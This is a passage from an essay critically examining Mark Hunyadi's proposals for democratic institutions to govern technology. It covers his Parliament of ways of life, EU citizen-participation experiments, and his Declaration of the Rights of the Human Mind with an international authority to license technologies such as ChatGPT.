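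Almazán Gómez is vaguer about how his own programme would begin. He does not describe who would carry new meanings from individuals to the rest of society, or where people would argue about them. They could do so in a parliament, or even in a weekend meeting of fourteen strangers. He also concedes at the end of his article that institutions need a minimum of stability and inertia to work, and that some alienation is probably unavoidable. If so, to reject Hunyadi's institution for its inertia, he would have to show that it would acquire too much, not merely some.

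### What a majority could impose

No French-language review of the book has been found, nor has any liberal critique of the Parliament. A liberal could still object that a body that decides how people should live could let a majority impose its way of life on everyone else. Suppose the Parliament agreed with Hunyadi about household robots and taxed them heavily. Most people would sweep by hand instead, but someone with severe arthritis would lose a machine that lets them keep their home clean without asking for help.

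Liberal philosophers designed their theories to prevent this. John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own place in society or idea of a good life, so that nobody could write their preferences into the rules. Espluga Casademont reports that Hunyadi answers in the book that Rawls and Habermas reason as though nothing lay between the individual and the state, when in fact a dense web of practices and expectations weighs on everyone, whatever their preferences. Hunyadi based his 2019 charge of paternalism on the same point.

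Hunyadi's answer shows that doing nothing is not neutral, since minorities already live with expectations that suit the majority. A parliament would improve their position in one respect, because people who lose a vote know who decided and can try to reverse the decision, which is impossible with an anonymous expectation. But it could also expose them to legal penalties, which expectations rarely carry. Someone who broke a law on household robots, for example, could end up in court. Hunyadi's answer is a reason to examine the present arrangement, but it does not entitle a majority to impose its own.

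Hunyadi's 2017 aim of a plurality of ways of life would reduce the danger, because a parliament that mostly kept options open would have less to impose. He does not say what should happen if its members preferred to close some. This is a practical matter because opinion in the 2014 consultation was divided by age and country. Among participants under 30, 45% wanted an economy without waste by 2050 "whatever it takes", compared with fewer than 30% of those over 70. Participants in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Lithuania consistently expected less of the EU than the average. A simple European majority could repeatedly outvote older people or these four countries.

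Deciding by consensus is only a partial remedy. In the Danish model, as Perko (2025) describes it, agreement does not come from a majority vote or from negotiation, so thirteen members cannot simply outvote the fourteenth, but they can still wear her down. Horst and Irwin, in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, argue that consensus is more than the absence of disagreement and is itself a political and ideological formation. Where everyone expects a joint document, the person who spoils it suffers for it, and Hunyadi worries about just this sort of expectation.

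Another difficulty is that a small panel may exclude minorities, as the British participation charity Involve warns in its guide *Consensus Conference*. If organisers drew fourteen people at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have a roughly even chance of getting no seat. The Danish Board balanced its panels by age, gender, education, occupation and region, but this did not ensure seats for religious minorities or people with disabilities. It also depended on volunteers. Of the 2,000 people selected for the teleworking conference, 115 expressed an interest.

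A larger assembly would improve minority representation, but a minority can be fully represented and still be outvoted. It would then need rights that the parliament could not override, and courts willing to enforce them. Hunyadi is right that these instruments of small ethics cannot set a society's direction, but the person with arthritis would need them if his parliament voted against her robot.

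## Since 2019: European citizen participation and Hunyadi's declaration of rights

In May 2021, six years after Hunyadi published his book, the European Union's institutions opened the Conference on the Future of Europe, which ran until May 2022. It combined a website open to every EU citizen with panels of people chosen by lot. The conference resembled parts of Hunyadi's proposal, and it is probably the closest anyone has come to a trial of the virtual parliament that Almazán Gómez reports. There is no sign that Hunyadi or the organisers connected it with the Parliament of ways of life.

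### The open website

In *Au-delà de la lecture fédéraliste*, Bailly (2025) studied how people used the website. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission ran the site, which was modelled on Decidim, the Barcelona platform. Anyone could make a proposal under one of nine headings, and comment and vote on other people's proposals. Users wrote in their own languages and the site translated. It recorded 53,502 participants, or about one EU citizen in 8,400. They made 17,405 proposals and 22,167 comments, little more than one comment per proposal.

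Most proposals drew no more than two comments, and a few persistent people could make a topic look popular. For example, 14 users wrote 131 comments on a proposal to stop changing the clocks twice a year. Of the fifteen much-discussed proposals that Bailly examined, two called for wider use of Esperanto. Besides voting, users answered and contradicted one another, including about what kind of Europe they wanted. The economic proposal with the most comments was for a European basic income, so at least some people raise questions about ways of life when they can choose the topic themselves.

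Bailly knew little about the users. A quick check of people who had made proposals found a Commission employee, someone from a European association and an official of the German foreign ministry. News of the site had spread mostly in pro-European circles, and users needed some confidence with computers and with political argument. A parliament with binding powers might attract a broader public, since more would depend on it, but lobbies would also have more reason to recruit supporters.

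An outside company then reduced 17,405 proposals to a document that a meeting could discuss. Bailly could not find out what criteria it used, and the most popular proposals did not automatically appear in its report. Any assembly in which the whole population may speak will need people to do this editing. In Hunyadi's parliament, these editors would have considerable influence over what counted as the common will, so it would matter who appointed them.

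### Eight hundred people chosen by lot

The organisers also selected 800 people by lot from the 27 member states and divided them into four panels, which each met three times between September 2021 and March 2022. A third of the members were between 16 and 25. Selection by lot reaches people who would never have looked for the website, though they can still decline.

Some panel members then joined politicians, trade unionists and employers in the plenary assembly, which agreed on the final proposals. The rules required agreement among the representatives of the European Parliament, national governments, the Commission and national parliaments. Citizens could record a disagreement but could not block a proposal.

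The plenary adopted 49 proposals containing more than 300 measures. According to Bailly, the EU institutions had never agreed whether the Conference should lead to constitutional reform. On its closing day, thirteen governments warned against premature attempts to change the treaties. The Commission took up many of the measures possible under the existing treaties. A month after the Conference closed, the European Parliament asked for a convention on treaty reform, and in November 2023 it proposed detailed amendments, but the governments did not act on them. A Parliament of ways of life with binding powers would need a treaty change, so the governments' unwillingness even to begin discussing one is discouraging for the proposal.

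### A panel on virtual worlds

The Commission kept the panels and now convenes them before some of its major proposals. One of the first dealt with virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that Facebook's parent company had been promoting as the metaverse. About 150 people, chosen at random from all the member states, met for three weekends between February and April 2023. The Commission asked them what vision, principles and actions should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds.

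The word "desirable" brings this close to the question Hunyadi accuses ethics committees of never asking. But the Commission assumed that Europe would develop virtual worlds and asked only what they should be like.

The panel made 23 recommendations. One of its principles was that using virtual worlds should be a free choice, with no disadvantage for people who stay out of them. In Hunyadi's terms, the members wanted virtual worlds to remain a lifestyle and not become a way of life. They reached this idea in a few weekends, presumably without having read him. The Commission included the principle in its strategy of July 2023, but subtitled the strategy "a head start in the next technological transition". The panel could not make the principle law, and it had no say in whether Europe should try to get ahead in this transition.

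### A right to an open future

By this time Hunyadi was looking beyond Europe. In his 2019 essay he had called for new institutions without naming the Parliament. In *L'idée d'un droit à un avenir ouvert* (Hunyadi, 2020), he imagines that democratic constitutions contain a right to an open future, much as the French constitution has included a right to a healthy environment since 2005. He thinks digital technology is closing the future by replacing what is possible with what is predictable. He compares this to satellite navigation, where a driver follows the result of a calculation instead of exploring with a paper map.

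Hunyadi separates what such a right would require for individuals from what it would require for society. To relieve the pressure on individuals, governments could ban the commercial extraction of personal data, prohibit cookies and strictly regulate online advertising. He accepts that ordinary liberal law could do all this, given the political will. In 2015 he had been much less willing to give individual rights any credit.

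Digital technology spreads as a *fait accompli*, and society has no institution that examines it as a whole. To address this, Hunyadi wants "institutions of the common" that operate on the same scale as the market, and he suggests a transnational one, perhaps a United Nations for digital technology. Its task would be to pluralise digital technology rather than police it, which recalls his 2017 aim of a plurality of ways of life. The Danish conferences on consumption and teleworking disprove his claim that technology assessment offices deal only with individual rights and freedoms.

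### The seabed as a model

Hunyadi's next version of the idea draws on the law of the sea. In *Le Second Âge de l'individu*, Hunyadi (2023) proposes declaring the human mind the common heritage of humanity and creating a "Council for the protection of the mind". He developed this into a short book, *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain* ("Universal Declaration of the Rights of the Human Mind"), which ends with a draft text resembling a treaty. Rise for the Mind, the group that campaigns for the Declaration, dates the book to 2024 on its *Our Teams* page.

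Hunyadi's *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain* opens with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted at Montego Bay, Jamaica, in 1982. Article 136 makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the common heritage of humanity. Nobody may own this area. States and companies may explore or mine it only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which is supposed to act for humanity as a whole and share the proceeds with developing countries.

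The order of reasoning attracts Hunyadi. Lawyers usually start from the rights people have over a thing, but here, he argues, they started from what the seabed itself requires and fitted everyone's rights to that. He adds that nobody lost an individual right, because the Convention rules out only exclusive appropriation.

He believes the mind can also be plundered, since technology companies take data from it for free and reshape the mind in the process. Hunyadi uses "mind" to mean above all the ability to act on what does not yet exist. Someone who wants to cross a road pictures being on the other side, and a cook has an idea of a good omelette before breaking any eggs. He argues that if devices satisfy every wish immediately, people lose the habit of looking beyond what is in front of them, and the ability weakens from lack of use. He cites a French survey of 21,000 adults on screen addiction,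 which links habits such as taking the phone to the table or to bed to isolation and poor sleep. These findings are not evidence that people have become worse at imagining alternatives.

The drafters could treat the seabed as a common heritage because nobody lives there and it lay outside every state's territory. Minds, by contrast, belong to people who live under governments and may object to having their minds called a common heritage. Hunyadi replies that he means a general form of relation to the world, not the sum of individual minds. That makes the idea less alarming, but it also makes it harder to say when someone has damaged what he wants to protect.

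The seabed regime also has weaknesses. Hunyadi admits that mining interests have infiltrated the Authority and that its two tasks, protecting the seabed and managing its exploitation, conflict. He thinks this conflict would not arise in a similar regime for the mind, because digital technology numbs the mind without destroying it. He does not discuss the United States, which never ratified the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. Since most of the companies Hunyadi worries about are American, such a regime for the mind could easily fail in the same way.

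### Eight articles and a High Authority

The two-page Declaration is written in the name of "the peoples of the Earth". The first of its eight articles describes the mind as free, inalienable and universal, but vulnerable because the world conditions it. The second protects it from harmful intrusion, including by digital technology, and adds a right to mental rest and a right not to be solicited. The third provides for an international authority, modelled on the one for the seabed, to regulate technologies that affect the mind and authorise their sale.

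Article 4 requires these technologies to respect human rights and benefit all of humanity, and adds a right to maintain "natural relations with the world". Articles 5 and 6 deal with fair access to education, culture and information, and with research on the mind that goes beyond the study of the brain. Article 7 provides for international sanctions for abuses. Under Article 8, the nations of the world adopt the Declaration and put it into practice.

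None of the articles mentions artificial intelligence by name, but Hunyadi discusses it at length in the book. He accepts that AI could help minds flourish as never before, but objects that it mostly serves economic growth and administrative efficiency. His main example is ChatGPT, which takes over the production of new and meaningful text. OpenAI released it worldwide in late 2022 without anyone's permission, whereas a new drug, he points out, has to pass trials first. His High International Authority of the Human Mind would have set conditions for ChatGPT's sale rather than banning it. The resulting delay would have given people time to prepare and to debate what they wanted it for.

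The comparison with drugs is useful, but Hunyadi does not suggest how to measure the standard he gives the Authority, the flourishing of the mind. A drug trial, by contrast, measures whether patients recover and what side effects they have. An examiner assessing ChatGPT might have found that it made some students lazier and helped others write in a foreign language for the first time. The Authority would then have had to decide which mattered more, the kind of decision Hunyadi once wanted citizens to make together.

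He also maintains that AI can by design only process what is given, whereas human intelligence lies in asking questions. This claim was debatable in 2024 and is difficult to defend now that AI systems propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them. His case for the Authority does not depend on it, because more inventive machines would give people even fewer occasions to use their own imagination.

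Hunyadi concedes that the Authority would at first have only moral authority. With only that, it could not have delayed ChatGPT's release unless OpenAI agreed. He does not explain how the Authority would acquire the licensing powers and sanctions in Articles 3 and 7, or who would sit on it. He wants it to be independent of bargaining between sovereign states, but member governments run the Seabed Authority, so copying that model would put governments in charge.

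### Why more rights?

Hunyadi's declaration of rights is a strange remedy, because he blames the ethics of rights for much of the problem. In 2023 he had insisted that more individual rights would not solve it. In 2024 he repeated his old complaint about small ethics, mocking the European Union's own declaration on digital rights for protecting people only insofar as they are connected, without asking whether they should be.

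He answers that the new rights belong to the human mind, not to individuals. The standard, he writes, must be "the life of the mind", which stands above individual rights without cancelling them. Rise for the Mind's *A Declaration, what for?* argues that human rights need "an additional tier" because a life in which machines set the terms of everything people do is compatible with every right they now have. Hunyadi also values the act of declaring. He says nobody should regret that the Declaration of the Rights of Man was declared, despite the many faults people have found in it, because it changed how human beings saw themselves.

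Things other than people can have legal rights. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed guardians to represent it. But several of Hunyadi's rights make sense only if individuals can claim them. A right not to be solicited protects someone whose phone keeps buzzing, and a right to natural relations with the world could let a pensioner insist on seeing a human official. Ogien's followers could accept both as ordinary individual rights. If these rights worked, rights could limit a way of life, contrary to what Hunyadi has argued since 2015.

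The rights that only the Authority could invoke are more troubling. Suppose it refused to license a chatbot because it made minds passive, but a million people still wanted to use it. The Authority would be protecting these people's minds against their own wishes. Hunyadi could reply that they had never had a chance to consider the alternatives. But he would then need some way for them to do so and decide, which the Parliament was meant to provide.

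### What became of the Parliament

Hunyadi does not mention the Parliament by name in the 2020 article or in his case for the High Authority, and the index of the 2023 book has an entry for ways of life but none for the Parliament. He may have spoken of it in interviews. In his writing, he has replaced it with other institutions, which are further removed from the citizens who were supposed to sit in the Parliament.

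Hunyadi also no longer puts the institution first, as he did in 2015, though he still wants one. In 2023 he writes that a politics of the common can emerge smoothly once education has prepared people's minds for it, and that everything else will follow. One person does something, another copies it, and what seemed daring becomes normal. This is close to Castoriadis's view, which Almazán Gómez had cited against him, and it leaves more room for the individual refusals that Hunyadi used to call politically insignificant.

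Hunyadi has since become a campaigner. On 12 February 2026, he and fourteen others, including Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped get the EU's AI Act through Parliament, signed the International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026). The signatories present their text as a continuation of several declarations, including Hunyadi's. They want limits on AI companions that simulate intimacy, and ask public authorities to name concrete measures within twelve months. These demands are more practical than a world authority for the mind. But the signatories base them on the individual's freedom of thought in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and also call for more European AI models, so they want to steer the digital system while helping to build it.

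A month later he launched a petition for Rise for the Mind. In *IA : Levons-nous pour protéger l'esprit humain* (2026), he calls for the drafting and international recognition of a universal declaration, but does not mention the High Authority. He also says the aim is not to slow innovation, though two years earlier he had listed a delay to ChatGPT as one of the Authority's benefits. At one count the petition had 414 signatures.
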